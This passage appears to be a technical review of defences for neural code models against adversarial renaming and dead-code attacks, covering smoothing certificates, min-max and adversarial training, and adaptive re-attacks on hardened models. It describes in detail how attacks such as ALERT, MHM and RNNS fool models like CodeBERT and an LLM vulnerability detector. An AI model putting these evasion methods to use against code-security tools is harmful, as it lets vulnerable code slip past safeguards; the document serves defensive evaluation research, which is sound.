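Randomised smoothing can give a guarantee for a new program without searching for its worst variant. The model classifies many randomly altered copies of an input, and the most common answer becomes the prediction. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gave the first tight guarantee of this kind, for images with random noise added. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019), Levine and Feizi hid most of the pixels instead of adding noise. Their argument also works for the names in a program.

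Suppose a program has h names. Each copy shows the model k of them, chosen at random, and replaces the others with a mask that reveals nothing about them. Let p be the share of all possible copies on which the model gives the right answer. An attacker now changes r of the names. Whenever the mask hides all r of those names, the copy is identical to a copy of the original program, so the model's answer is the same. The attack can affect only copies that show at least one changed name, and their share is

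Δ = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k)

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k names out of h. The share of right answers can therefore fall by at most Δ. If p − Δ is above 0.5, the right answer keeps its majority whatever new names the attacker chooses.

Suppose a function has 20 names, each copy shows only one of them, and the model is right on 80% of the copies. Changing five names affects 25% of the copies, so the model is still right on at least 55%. Changing six could lower that to exactly 50%, which is not a majority, so the guarantee covers up to five changes.

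The guarantee shrinks quickly as the model sees more names. For a function with 20 names and a model that is right on 95% of copies, it covers the following numbers of changes:

| Names shown in each copy | Changes covered |
|---|---|
| 0 | All 20 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 |

The first row is equivalent to giving every name a standard form. In practice, a model that receives fewer names is also less accurate. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on small images of handwritten digits. Accuracy was about 32% when the model received five of the 784 pixels and about 97% when it received 45. With 45 pixels, the guarantee covered any change to eight pixels for at least half of the images.

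Levine and Feizi trained the model on randomly masked images because it must handle masked inputs. This is a form of random data augmentation, but the guarantee comes from the vote. Training only helps widen the winning margin.

In practice, p must be estimated from a sample. If the model is right on 100 random copies out of 100, p is at least 93.3% with 99.9% confidence. Levine and Feizi add that the guarantee applies to a vote over all possible copies, but a deployed system counts only a sample of them and may occasionally get a close vote wrong. For images, *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) found that the settings that gave strong guarantees were not the ones that stopped practical attacks while preserving accuracy.

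### A certificate for code models

*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* claims the first certified guarantee for neural code models. For each program, its method, ENBECOME, does the following:

1. Choose 90% of the program's names at random.
2. Insert, replace or delete random characters in each chosen name, making the same change wherever the name occurs.
3. Repeat this to make 100 different copies.
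4. Return the model's most common answer on those copies.

The method uses the votes to compute a certified radius, the number of names an attacker could supposedly change without affecting the answer, at 99.9% confidence. The average radius was 1.63 names for detecting defects, where programs had 6.55 names on average, and 2.39 out of 8.20 for recognising pairs of programs that do the same thing. An individual program may have a smaller radius. The certificate covers only renaming, and it applies only to the model with voting, not the original model.

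The proof assumes that the copies hide the chosen names, so that two versions of a program become identical once every name on which they differ is hidden. ENBECOME edits those names instead. It might turn `len` into `lqn` and `total` into `totxal`, which are still different, so the model may treat the two copies differently. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the method as used in the experiments.

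The second gap would remain even with proper masks. The proof limits the drop in right answers to p × Δ, which is smaller than Levine and Feizi's limit of Δ. In the example with 20 names, one name shown and p = 0.8, changing seven names gives Δ = 7/20. At least 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.35, or 52%, of the answers would then be right, so the certificate would cover seven changes. But if the model is right only on copies showing one of 16 particular names, and the attacker changes seven of those 16 to names that mislead it, the model is right on only nine of the 20 copies and the vote gives the wrong answer.

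The smaller limit holds if the model is no more likely to be right on copies that show a changed name than on other copies, but an attacker can choose names for which this is false. Zeng and colleagues use the same formula for ordinary text but call it an approximation. They support it with an experiment that changed words at random positions, which again describes the average case, not the worst. Their main result, that more than half of the news articles they tested could withstand any change to five words, depends on this approximation.

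Using real masks and Levine and Feizi's limit could close both gaps. But the certified radii would generally be smaller, and the model would probably need training on masked programs, so the method would lose the advantage of needing no training.

ENBECOME may still be a useful defence without a valid certificate. Averaged over three attacks, it lowered the attack success rate for CodeBERT on defect detection from 42.4% to 9.7%, while accuracy stayed at about 62%. Each prediction took 0.72 seconds, compared with about 0.01 seconds for models given extra training instead. But these results depend on the attacks used. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, a similar vote over five randomly renamed copies lowered the success rate of a gradient-guided renaming attack by only 1.6 to 8.9 percentage points.

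## Which method did better when both were tested on the same models?

Min-max training beat random augmentation in the most complete comparison of the two, though its lead varied a lot between datasets. Adversarial fine-tuning was nearly useless in one study, but in another it worked about as well as training on adversarial examples from the start. All of these comparisons date from 2023 or earlier and used models that are small or simple compared with today's.

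### Random edits against min-max training

Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained two kinds of network, seq2seq and code2seq, to name methods. They used four datasets, two of Java code and two of Python, and four ways of training:

- ordinary training
- augmentation with random edits
- min-max training with random names, which searches only for the most harmful type of edit
- full min-max training, which also picks the names by gradient

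They then attacked the trained models with single edits. The table gives seq2seq's F1 scores under attack on two of the datasets, CodeSearchNet Java and java-small.

| Training | CodeSearchNet Java | java-small |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.2 | 23.3 |
| Augmentation | 21.4 | 27.8 |
| Min-max, random names | 30.1 | 27.5 |
| Min-max, names chosen by gradient | 32.8 | 32.0 |

Full min-max training did better than augmentation on both datasets. It raised the score by 15.6 points on CodeSearchNet Java, nearly doubling it, but by only 8.7 on java-small. Augmentation gave similar improvements on both, 4.2 and 4.5 points, which is about a quarter of the min-max improvement on CodeSearchNet Java and half of it on java-small.

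Min-max training did better than augmentation on code2seq. It raised the score under attack by between 2.8 and 7.9 points, depending on the dataset, while augmentation changed it by between −1.2 and +0.7. But code2seq gained less from min-max training than seq2seq did on the two Java datasets above. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues call it surprising that a state-of-the-art architecture was harder to make robust than a simpler one. They add that code2seq had weaknesses that seq2seq didn't share.

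According to the same abstract, robust training beat augmentation in all the paper's evaluations. This must refer to the full method, because the version with random names scored 0.3 points below augmentation on java-small. Although the models had trained only on single edits, they were also fairly robust against an attacker who could make five in a row.

Robust training also improved the models' performance on code from sources they hadn't been trained on, but it didn't clearly help when they were moved from one programming language to another.

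### How much of the gain comes from choosing the names?

The last two rows of the table differ only in how the training procedure fills in the names. Choosing them by gradient added 2.7 points on CodeSearchNet Java and 4.5 on java-small.

On CodeSearchNet Java, full min-max training led augmentation by 11.4 points. With random names the lead was still 8.7 points, so choosing the names by gradient accounts for about a quarter of it. On java-small, the lead was 4.2 points, and all of it depended on choosing the names by gradient.

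It's harder to say where the 8.7 points came from, because the step from augmentation to min-max training with random names changes three things at once:

| | Augmentation | Min-max, random names |
|---|---|---|
| New names | Random, drawn once | Random, redrawn during training |
| Type of edit | Random | The type with the highest loss on the batch |
| Training loss | Every program counts equally | 0.4 for the original, 0.6 for the edited version |

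Any of these three changes could have helped. Redrawing the names shows the model more names, and picking the worst type of edit focuses training on the edits that currently do the most damage. The third change might matter even without a search, since it alters how much edited programs count in training relative to clean ones.

If redrawing the names helped, it was probably by teaching the model to rely less on names in general, rather than by turning up the most harmful names, which random draws rarely find.

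Separating the effects of the three changes would require testing them one at a time, for instance by training on augmented data where the only change is that names are redrawn. The results show that the whole min-max procedure beats augmentation, but not that searching for the worst variant is the main reason. On CodeSearchNet Java, a better-designed form of augmentation might have closed much of the gap.

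The test also suited the full method, because the attack used gradients to choose names, just as the training had. The difference between training with random names and training with gradient-chosen names might be smaller or larger against an attack that searches differently.

### Adversarial training and fine-tuning on code2vec

Yefet and colleagues compared adversarial training with adversarial fine-tuning on code2vec, using the renaming attack described earlier. Their adversarial training attacks the model throughout. For each training program x, it makes an edited version x′ with one step of the attack and lowers the sum of the two losses:

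L(θ, x, y) + L(θ, x′, y)

This is a rough form of min-max training that gives the clean program equal weight. Its search takes only one step, so it is weaker than the attack used in the tests, which takes up to two steps and follows the two best names at each.

For adversarial fine-tuning, they first trained the model on unmodified programs until it performed as well as it could. They then made a single further pass through the training set, using only the edited versions:

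L(θ, x′, y)

Their description doesn't make clear whether the attack targeted the finished model or its changing weights during that pass. Either way, the model trained on one adversarial version of each program and no clean programs in that pass.

They also tested defences that don't train on adversarial examples. One is a filter that looks for a variable name that doesn't fit its surroundings. It measures the distance between each variable's embedding and the average embedding of the other names and constants in the function. If the most distant variable is beyond a set threshold, the filter replaces it with an "unknown" symbol before code2vec reads the code. Another defence shrinks the vocabulary so that all rare names become "unknown".

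The table gives F1 without an attack, then the percentage of methods on which each attack failed. Some attacks aimed for any wrong answer, and others for a specific one, the method name `run`. Here "dead code" means one added variable that the program never uses.

| Defence | F1, no attack | Renaming, any error | Renaming, to `run` | Dead code, any error | Dead code, to `run` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
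| None | 100 | 6.0 | 51.5 | 22.8 | 77.6 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.1 | 13.6 | 68.9 | 31.1 | 56.6 |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 68.8 | 94.5 | 99.3 | 99.98 |
| Filter for odd names | 97.9 | 74.4 | 96.5 | 96.7 | 95.8 |
| Vocabulary of 10,000 | 92.7 | 6.6 | 45.8 | 31.1 | 94.6 |
| Retrained without variable names | 90.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Adversarial training did far better than adversarial fine-tuning in every column. Fine-tuning lowered F1 by 15 points, and 86% of the renaming attacks still succeeded. It also made the model easier to fool in one test, where the attacker added a variable to make the model answer `run`. That attack failed on 77.6% of methods before fine-tuning and 56.6% afterwards.

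Cutting the vocabulary to 10,000 names, which involves no adversarial examples, compares well with this version of fine-tuning. It kept a higher F1 and averaged 44.5% over the four attack columns, against 42.6% for fine-tuning and 39.5% for the undefended model. Neither method is much of a defence.

Yefet and colleagues call the poor result surprising and don't explain it. F1 probably dropped partly because the fine-tuning data included no clean programs. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned their detector on a mixture with 70% original programs and saw almost no change in clean accuracy. A single pass may also have been too short to fix the names that were still harmful after the first corrections. So the experiment is good evidence against a single pass of fine-tuning on adversarial examples alone, but weaker evidence against adversarial fine-tuning in general.

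Adversarial training accounts for only about 4 points of the 5-point drop in F1, because retraining with no defence also lowered the score by about a point. Most of the loss was in recall, the share of the words in the true name that the model produced. Recall was 93.0, while precision, the share of the model's words that were right, was 98.1. The defended model therefore tended to leave words out more than it added wrong ones.

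The defences look better in the targeted-attack columns because forcing a particular wrong answer is harder than causing any error. Yefet and colleagues repeated the targeted attacks with ten different target names. On average, renaming failed on 61.5% of methods for the undefended model, 90.3% with the filter and 92.8% after adversarial training. The filter did better than adversarial training on six of the ten targets, but it did badly on a few, such as `load`, where the attack failed only 60.3% of the time, while adversarial training never fell below 78.2% on any target.

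The filter looks like the better choice because it needs no retraining and its threshold can be adjusted at any time, but it was tested against an attacker that didn't know it was there. Removing variable names altogether was the safest option against these two attacks, though its F1 was 4.6 points lower than that of adversarial training. Anyone worried only about attacks on names would have to choose between the guarantee that removing them provides and the higher F1.

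### Five procedures side by side

*A comparative study of adversarial training methods*, by Li and colleagues (a different team from the one behind SPACE), is the broadest comparison of training procedures. It compared five: adversarial fine-tuning; min-max training; direct mixing, which adds the edited programs to the training set; composite loss, which gives clean and edited programs separate terms in the training loss; and min-max training with a composite loss. Chen, Sun and colleagues' (2024) review of 68 papers, *Security of Language Models for Code*, summarises the study's findings without giving figures.

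The tests covered two tasks, summarising code with code2seq and identifying a program's author with an older neural network. No way of choosing the training examples was best on both tasks. Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who tested only method naming, found a more favourable result for min-max training. Min-max training did better the more often it renewed its edited programs, so Li and colleagues recommend training for longer to gain robustness.

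Li and colleagues found that composite loss was generally better than ordinary loss, which treats all programs alike. It made models more robust when the procedure used a min-max objective, but less robust when the procedure resembled augmentation. This matters for the seq2seq results because min-max training with random names differs from augmentation in three ways, one of which is its composite loss.

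They also found that robustness came mainly from training on adversarial examples, and less from training on programs whose edits weren't chosen by an attack. The java-small results agree, because min-max training beat augmentation there only when it used gradient-chosen names. The CodeSearchNet results agree less well, because random names alone produced most of the improvement.

Adversarial fine-tuning did much better here than it had on code2vec. It took less time than training from scratch, could give more robustness than composite loss, and was about as good as direct mixing. A few passes were enough, and more didn't help. The contrast with code2vec is greatest for composite loss. On code2vec, the adversarial training of Yefet and colleagues, which uses a composite loss, beat fine-tuning by 55 percentage points against renaming.

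This could be because the studies used different models and tasks, and their attacks allowed different edits. Yefet and colleagues also trained for only one pass, using only adversarial programs. "Adversarial fine-tuning" covers all of these set-ups, so neither result establishes how well it would work with a careful mix of original and adversarial programs and repeated training.

### Attacking once or several times

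CARROT, a method from 2022, helps show whether renewing or strengthening the attack during training improves robustness. It periodically attacks the model and adds the new adversarial examples to the training set, so it falls between a single round of augmentation and min-max training. Chen and colleagues report that CARROT made models 5.3 times as robust on average, compared with 1.7 times for training on examples from MHM, the renaming attack that Zhang and colleagues ran once before retraining. The tests included identifying what a program does, spotting duplicated code and predicting defects.

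CARROT also uses a different attack to make its examples, so the threefold difference may come partly from better examples and partly from renewing them. The two averages aren't enough to separate these effects.

*Discrete Adversarial Attack to Models of Code* (2023) focuses on the strength of the search. Its defence, EverI, combines behaviour-preserving edits to a program, searches for the resulting version with the highest loss, and trains on it. Chen and colleagues report that, on CodeBERT, code2vec and a graph network, EverI was more effective against attacks that edit programs than both earlier adversarial training and the filter for odd names. This result fits Srikant and colleagues' finding that a stronger search during training gives more protection.

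EverI's result is about which form of min-max training works best, and doesn't directly measure how much better min-max training does than random augmentation. For a pre-trained model like CodeBERT, the closest comparison is the test in which SPACE did better than adding edited programs. But Wang and colleagues got disappointing results when they retested SPACE, so that test isn't a firm basis for preferring min-max training on pre-trained models.

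### What the extra robustness costs

Yefet and colleagues report that their adversarial training took about three times as long as ordinary training. This is consistent with the procedure, which computes one gradient to choose the new name and two more to train on the original and edited programs.

A more thorough search takes more computation. The table lists how much each procedure adds to ordinary training, but the figures come from different models and hardware, so they show only the rough scale.

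| Procedure | Added work |
|---|---|
| Vahdat Pour and colleagues, guided edits added once | Code2seq trained for eight days instead of four, plus about ten hours to make the edits |
| Yin and colleagues, adversarial fine-tuning | An attack on 10% of the programs, then one pass over a mixed set |
| Yefet and colleagues, adversarial training | About three times the training time |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues, full min-max on code2seq | About 12 hours each time it renews the names, at the speed of their later tests |
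| Mądry and colleagues, seven-step attack on images | About eight gradient computations per update instead of one |

Adversarial fine-tuning takes the least time when a trained model already exists. Augmentation can be slow because a larger training set takes longer to process, and for Vahdat Pour and colleagues this took far more time than the search for guided copies of programs. Using a guided copy of every program instead of one random copy may therefore add little to the total time.

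Much of the computation in min-max training goes into choosing the names. On CodeSearchNet Java, seq2seq scored 30.1 with random names, which need no gradient search, and 32.8 with the full method. Someone short of computing time might reasonably accept the lower score. On java-small, however, random names would have removed the method's entire advantage over augmentation, and there is no obvious way to tell in advance which of the two datasets a new one will resemble.

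These differences in training time also complicate the comparison of robustness, because a method that takes three times as long has had three times the computation to improve the model. A fair comparison would give augmentation the same amount of computation, perhaps by training for longer and drawing new random edits on every pass. The extra training might help on CodeSearchNet Java, but it might not on code2seq, where augmentation sometimes lowered the score.

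Clean accuracy seems to depend more on whether training includes clean programs than on which family a method belongs to. It fell when Yefet and colleagues fine-tuned without clean programs, as it did when Mądry and colleagues trained without clean images. It fell little or not at all when Zhang and colleagues kept clean programs in training, and the same was true of CLAWSAT, which also keeps them. Vahdat Pour and colleagues kept them too, but accuracy still fell.

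### No matched test on recent language models

No one appears to have published a comparison of augmentation, adversarial fine-tuning and min-max training on the same code language model from 2025 or 2026. Recent work has mostly focused on augmentation. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each of six base models 14 times, once on the original requests and 13 times on differently edited versions, which produced 84 models. They compared kinds and mixtures of edits in detail, but they prepared all the edits in advance and trained no model against a continuing attack.

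*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of language models for code, calls "adversarial training through data augmentation" the main emerging defence against behaviour-preserving edits, a phrase that combines the two families. The survey describes adding automatically disguised harmful code to the training data so that a model learns to recognise it. It warns that poorly balanced data can make the model worse at ordinary code or leave it open to new kinds of attack, and it calls for tools that can produce varied, provably correct edits.

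Applying the older results to these models would be risky. One problem is size, although Liu and colleagues' largest models, with 7 billion weights, are only about 20 times as large as code2vec, which has about 350 million. Code2vec also has few layers of computation between the names and the answer, and Yefet and colleagues suggest that this is partly why it was so easy to fool. On their two graph networks, which have more layers and chose between at most five answers, renaming attacks failed 58% and 84% of the time with no defence, and a defence has less to add when a model is already robust.

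Pre-training also changes the starting point. Seq2seq, code2seq and code2vec learned their tasks from scratch, so the training method shaped everything they learned. A pre-trained language model has already learned from an enormous amount of other code, and fine-tuning can strengthen or damage what it learned. Any comparison on such a model would therefore need the control that Liu and colleagues used, a version fine-tuned on unedited data.

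## What happens when the attacker targets the hardened model?

A hardened model, meaning one trained to resist attacks, can handle nearly all the old adversarial examples and still fail on new ones generated against it. In one recent test on code search, fine-tuning removed 90% of the effect of the old attacks but only 13% of the effect of attacks recomputed against the fine-tuned model.

### Why old examples aren't enough

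In the three-name example, fine-tuning stopped the stored attack on `safe`, but a new search found `ok`. Real stored attacks leave similar gaps because most attacks stop at the first edit that works, without recording others. Testing a defence therefore requires a new search against the hardened model.

Image researchers learned this from a series of failed defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on making the model's gradients useless to an attacker, for example by adding randomness. A gradient search then fails to find adversarial examples, although they still exist. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks that worked around this, breaking six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

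Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 more in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though the designers of those defences had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. Running a new search on the defended model is therefore only a minimum, and the search also has to suit the defence. A search may fail because it is weak rather than because the model is robust.

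### ALERT and its stored examples

*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presented both a defence and ALERT, one of the attacks used earlier to test SPACE and MARVEL. ALERT was designed to choose new variable names that a human reviewer would accept. In one C function, MHM fooled a model by renaming `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, while ALERT did so by renaming it to `queue`.

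They fine-tuned CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT for three tasks: detecting vulnerabilities in the Devign functions, recognising clones (pairs of programs that do the same thing), and identifying a program's author. ALERT succeeded against CodeBERT on 53.6%, 27.8% and 35.8% of inputs respectively. They then hardened each model as follows:

1. Run ALERT on every training program that the model gets right and that has a local variable to rename.
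2. Keep one edited version of each program. This is the first version that fools the model or, if none does, the one that most lowers its confidence in the right answer.
3. Add these versions to the original training set with the right labels.
4. Fine-tune the same model on the combined set.

This is a single round of adversarial fine-tuning, much like that of Yin and colleagues, except that the attack covers every suitable program instead of a tenth of them.

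Yang and colleagues tested the hardened models on the adversarial examples that had fooled the original ones. The table gives the share that the hardened models got right. The MHM examples come from a version of MHM limited to the same natural-looking names that ALERT uses.

| Task | CodeBERT, ALERT examples | CodeBERT, MHM examples | GraphCodeBERT, ALERT examples | GraphCodeBERT, MHM examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
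| Vulnerability detection | 88.11% | 80.46% | 89.04% | 80.81% |
| Clone detection | 87.31% | 59.33% | 91.70% | 48.28% |
| Authorship | 87.36% | 63.89% | 96.21% | 98.72% |
| Average | 87.59% | 67.89% | 92.32% | 75.93% |

Yang and colleagues report 87.59% and 92.32% as improvements in robustness. Both figures are measured from a baseline of zero, because the test contains only examples that the original model got wrong.

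The test does establish a lower limit on the remaining vulnerability. ALERT originally succeeded on 53.62% of the functions it attacked, and the hardened CodeBERT still failed on 11.89% of the stored vulnerability examples, so the old examples alone still fool it on about 6% of the attacked functions. Without a new search, the true figure could be anywhere from about 6% to 100%.

As in Yin and colleagues' second experiment, a model can also score well just by making different mistakes. A second clone detector with 97% accuracy, whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's, would get about 97% of the stored examples right, more than the hardened CodeBERT. In practice, two models trained on the same data share many mistakes, so the second detector would score below 97%.

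The MHM columns contain an early warning. Both attacks drew on the same pool of names, and only the search was different, but the hardened CodeBERT failed on about 41% of MHM's clone examples. (GraphCodeBERT's 48.28% is less reliable, since MHM had fooled the original model on only 3.4% of clone pairs and so left few examples to test.)

### New searches on the same models

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, ran new attacks on the three hardened CodeBERT models from the ALERT project. (This is not the team that created MHM.) Their attack, RNNS, chooses from real variable names in public code and uses the results of earlier attempts to predict which names are worth trying next. It needs only the model's output probabilities.

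They also attacked undefended CodeBERT models on the same tasks. They don't compare the two sets of results themselves, but the table shows the attack success rates side by side.

| Task | RNNS, undefended | RNNS, hardened | MHM, undefended | MHM, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 69.18% | 95.37% | 50.51% | 92.23% |
| Clone detection | 46.50% | 12.90% | 39.66% | 28.17% |
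| Authorship | 73.39% | 51.88% | 64.70% | 43.26% |

The three hardened models all scored between 87% and 88% on ALERT's stored examples. Under a new RNNS search, the attack success rates were 95%, 13% and 52%. The scores on stored examples did not distinguish the robust model from the nearly defenceless one.

For vulnerability detection, the hardened model did worse than the undefended one against both attacks. RNNS also needed fewer queries to fool it, an average of 282 per function compared with 588 for the undefended model.

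The comparison is imperfect because Zhang and colleagues trained their own undefended models, which may differ from the ones that Yang and colleagues hardened. The two teams' models are probably very similar for vulnerability and clone detection, where their accuracy matches to two decimal places. But their accuracy differs for authorship (82.57% against 90.35%), so the improvement in that row is less certain.

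RNNS and MHM also searched a wider range of names here than ALERT had used in training, so S(x) was larger in the test. That could explain why the hardened detector remained vulnerable, but not why it did worse than the undefended model, which withstood more of the attacks with the same range of names. Zhang and colleagues offer no explanation. A detector with only 64% accuracy may have low confidence in many of its predictions, so a small change in its weights could make many of them easy to reverse.

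### A single round can still help

Adversarial examples made in advance can sometimes protect against a new attack. Zhang and colleagues also hardened CodeBERT, using RNNS to make adversarial examples from the whole training set. They trained on these with a contrastive method, then attacked the new models. Contrastive training generally teaches a model to represent a program and its edited copy in similar ways, as CLAWSAT does in pre-training. Each cell gives the attack's success rate against the undefended model, followed by its rate against the retrained one. The Java250 task is to recognise which of 250 programming problems a Java program solves.

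| Task | RNNS | MHM | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 69.18% → 40.46% | 50.51% → 23.69% | 52.29% → 24.53% |
| Authorship | 73.39% → 19.81% | 64.70% → 23.58% | 34.98% → 14.28% |
| Java250 | 75.12% → 19.67% | 74.03% → 6.65% | 50.50% → 42.91% |

All nine rates fell, and accuracy on unmodified programs rose slightly for vulnerability detection and Java250, and by 8 points for authorship. The protection was uneven, though. On Java250, retraining nearly stopped MHM but barely affected ALERT, so testing only with MHM would have made the model look much safer than it was.

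On vulnerability detection, RNNS succeeded against these models 40% of the time, compared with 95% against ALERT's. The two defences differ in the training method and in the attack that supplied the examples, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test these separately. The broader pool of names in RNNS may have helped as much as the contrastive method.

### A code-search model before and after fine-tuning

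The clearest comparison of old and new attacks comes from code search. *Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026, not the team behind MARVEL) studies models that turn a request and each piece of code into lists of numbers, then rank the code by how similar its list is to the request's. The attacker renames things in an irrelevant function to make it look more similar to a chosen request.

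Similarity is scored in points, with 100 for a perfect match. For CodeT5+, a small model with 110 million weights, the right function scored an average of 54 points on a set of Python requests and an irrelevant one scored 21. An irrelevant function therefore needs about 33 more points to match a typical right answer, and the attack added about 40.

That is enough to disrupt a search. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues added 20 altered functions to a collection of 500, one aimed at each of 20 search requests. They measured the results by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which gives a request 100 points if the right function comes first, 50 if it comes second, 33 if it comes third, and so on, and averages the points over all requests. CodeT5+'s MRR dropped from 79.0 to 40.8. The right function usually stayed in the top five but lost first place.

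Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned CodeT5+ in two ways. The robust-only version trained on requests paired with the right function, with adversarial functions as the wrong answers. The mixed version also trained on ordinary search data. They tested both versions with stored attacks made on the original CodeT5+, attacks made on another search model, OASIS, and new attacks computed on the fine-tuned weights. The last three columns give the average change in similarity.

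| Model | MRR, no attack | Stored attack | Attack made on OASIS | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.4 | +39.90 | +22.25 | Same as stored |
| Mixed fine-tuning | 72.3 | +4.00 | +4.42 | +34.70 |
| Robust-only fine-tuning | 34.1 | −22.70 | −15.70 | +7.14 |

Without the last column, mixed fine-tuning would look almost completely successful, because it kept the model's search quality and reduced the stored attack's effect from 39.90 points to 4.00. Attacks made on OASIS seemed to confirm this result. But neither they nor the stored attack were made using the fine-tuned weights, so these tests did not show what a new search for attacks on the fine-tuned model would find.

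The new attack raised similarity by 34.70 points, about the size of the original gap between irrelevant and right functions. (Fine-tuning may have changed that gap, so this is only a rough guide to how often an altered function would come first.)

The new examples also worked on models not involved in the fine-tuning, raising similarity by 15.5 points on OASIS and 29.9 on the 7-billion-parameter Nomic-embed-code. In a separate test, attacks made on the original CodeT5+ had raised it by 18.2 and 39.3 points, respectively. The mixed model therefore still seems to rely on names much as other search models do.

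After robust-only fine-tuning, the new attack raised similarity by only 7.14 points, but the fine-tuning cut MRR by more than half. The small rise is hard to interpret in such a poor model, since a model that gave every function the same similarity would resist the attack perfectly. Wang and colleagues measured the attacks on the fine-tuned models by similarity, not by where the correct function ranked, so these results don't show which version would return more correct answers under attack.

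The negative numbers for the robust-only model mean that the old attack made altered functions less similar to the request, on average, than they had been before. This suggests that the model had learned to recognise traces of that attack and score such code lower, as the image classifier of Mądry and colleagues seems to have done with one-step attacks. An attacker who searches again avoids those traces. The new attack also has a built-in advantage, because it keeps the original function when no renaming helps and so its average can't fall below zero.

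### A vulnerability detector that got worse at renaming

A new attack on a hardened vulnerability detector gave a mixed result. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose language model that they had prompted to act as a detector. The training data contained unmodified vulnerable functions, 500 safe functions, and attacked functions with all five of their kinds of edit: a renamed variable, a comment, an unused macro, a disabled `#ifdef` block and dead code. (A macro is a named shorthand in C, and `#ifdef` tells the compiler to skip a block of code unless a certain name is defined.)

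After fine-tuning, they repeated the search on the new weights with a different random seed and tested the results on functions held out of training. The table gives the attack success rates and the share of all vulnerable functions that the detector still catches under attack, which is the detection rate on unmodified code multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. That detection rate fell from 31.04% to 24.72% after fine-tuning. The last two columns are approximate because the two models faced different sets of functions.

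| Edit | Attack success before | Attack success after | Still caught before | Still caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 43.49% | 89.56% | 17.5% | 2.6% |
| Comment | 42.01% | 0.16% | 18.0% | 24.7% |
| `#ifdef` block | 99.03% | 0.00% | 0.3% | 24.7% |
| Macro | 65.46% | 16.91% | 10.7% | 20.5% |
| Dead code | 86.66% | 68.20% | 4.1% | 7.9% |
| Any of the five | 99.87% | 96.12% | 0.04% | 1.0% |

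Fine-tuning almost eliminated attacks through comments and `#ifdef` blocks, but it doubled the success of renaming. Renaming variables alone would get an attacker past the original detector on 43% of the vulnerabilities it caught, and past the hardened one on 90%. The training data included renamed functions, so the model had already seen this kind of edit. Sun and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the model more sensitive to variable names, but they didn't test this explanation.

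An attacker who can choose among the five edits will pick whichever works. Of the vulnerabilities each model detected before any edits, the original still detected 0.13% whichever edit was used, and the hardened model 3.88%. Allowing for the hardened model's lower detection rate, it would catch about ten of every 1,000 vulnerable functions under attack, whereas the original would catch fewer than one. This is an improvement, but neither model would be useful as a safeguard.

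A much simpler defence achieves most of what the fine-tuning did. Sun and colleagues also tried deleting comments and preprocessor lines, such as macros and `#ifdef`, before the detector reads the code. This reduced the success rate of all three attacks to zero, and no new search can get around it because the model never sees the text the attacker put in those lines. Llama also caught more of the unmodified vulnerabilities, 1,685 instead of 1,552, while false alarms on safe functions rose only from 16.8% to 18.0%. Deletion does not undo renaming or remove dead code, the two edits that still worked well against the fine-tuned model.

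### How much depends on the search?

A new attack involves some luck, because the result depends on where the search starts and which functions it works from. Sun and colleagues repeated the renaming attack on three undefended models, with three random seeds each:

| Model | Average success | Spread between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CodeAstra | 80.7% | ±9.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | ±11.3 points |
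| StarCoder2-15B | 17.6% | ±6.8 points |

The hardened Llama was attacked with only one seed. Renaming succeeded 89.56% of the time, which exceeds the undefended average by more than five times the spread of the undefended results. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the increase, although how much the hardened model's own results would vary is unknown. The fall in dead code's success rate, from 86.66% to 68.20%, is less certain because it compares two single runs. If dead code varies as much as renaming does, the 18-point difference could easily be partly chance.

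The very low figures are also somewhat suspect. Against the undefended Llama, attacks through comments succeeded 42.01% of the time when the search used the model's own weights, but 64.50% of the time when the text came from a search on a different model. For macros, the figures were 65.46% and 96.33%. More knowledge of the target should make an attack stronger, so these results suggest that the search on the target missed adversarial examples that existed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner treat such a result as a warning sign in tests of image defences.

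The same thing could have happened with the hardened model. Sun and colleagues report only the new search on its own weights, not attacks carried over from other models, so the 0.16% for comments may be too low. A more cautious test would run several attacks on the hardened model, including some from other models, and count a program as safe only if they all failed.

The majority vote over five randomly renamed copies, which barely weakened Sun and colleagues' renaming attack, faced an easier test. Each copy had up to two variables renamed, and the attack success rates were as follows:

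| Model | No vote | With vote |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.49% | 34.57% |
| CodeAstra | 85.41% | 82.71% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 16.27% | 14.63% |

The attack appears to have targeted the models without the vote, so it counts as a stored attack for this defence. An attacker who took the vote into account might do even better, but testing that is unnecessary because the defence already fails the easier test.

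A short calculation helps explain the failure. If a function has ten names, the attacker has changed one of them, and each of five copies has two names replaced, then on average only one copy loses the attacker's name. Even if the detector were right on every copy without that name, the majority vote would be correct only when the name disappeared from at least three copies, which happens about 6% of the time. Renaming more variables in each copy would remove the attacker's name more often, but would also hide more of the information that the detector uses.

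### What follows for min-max training

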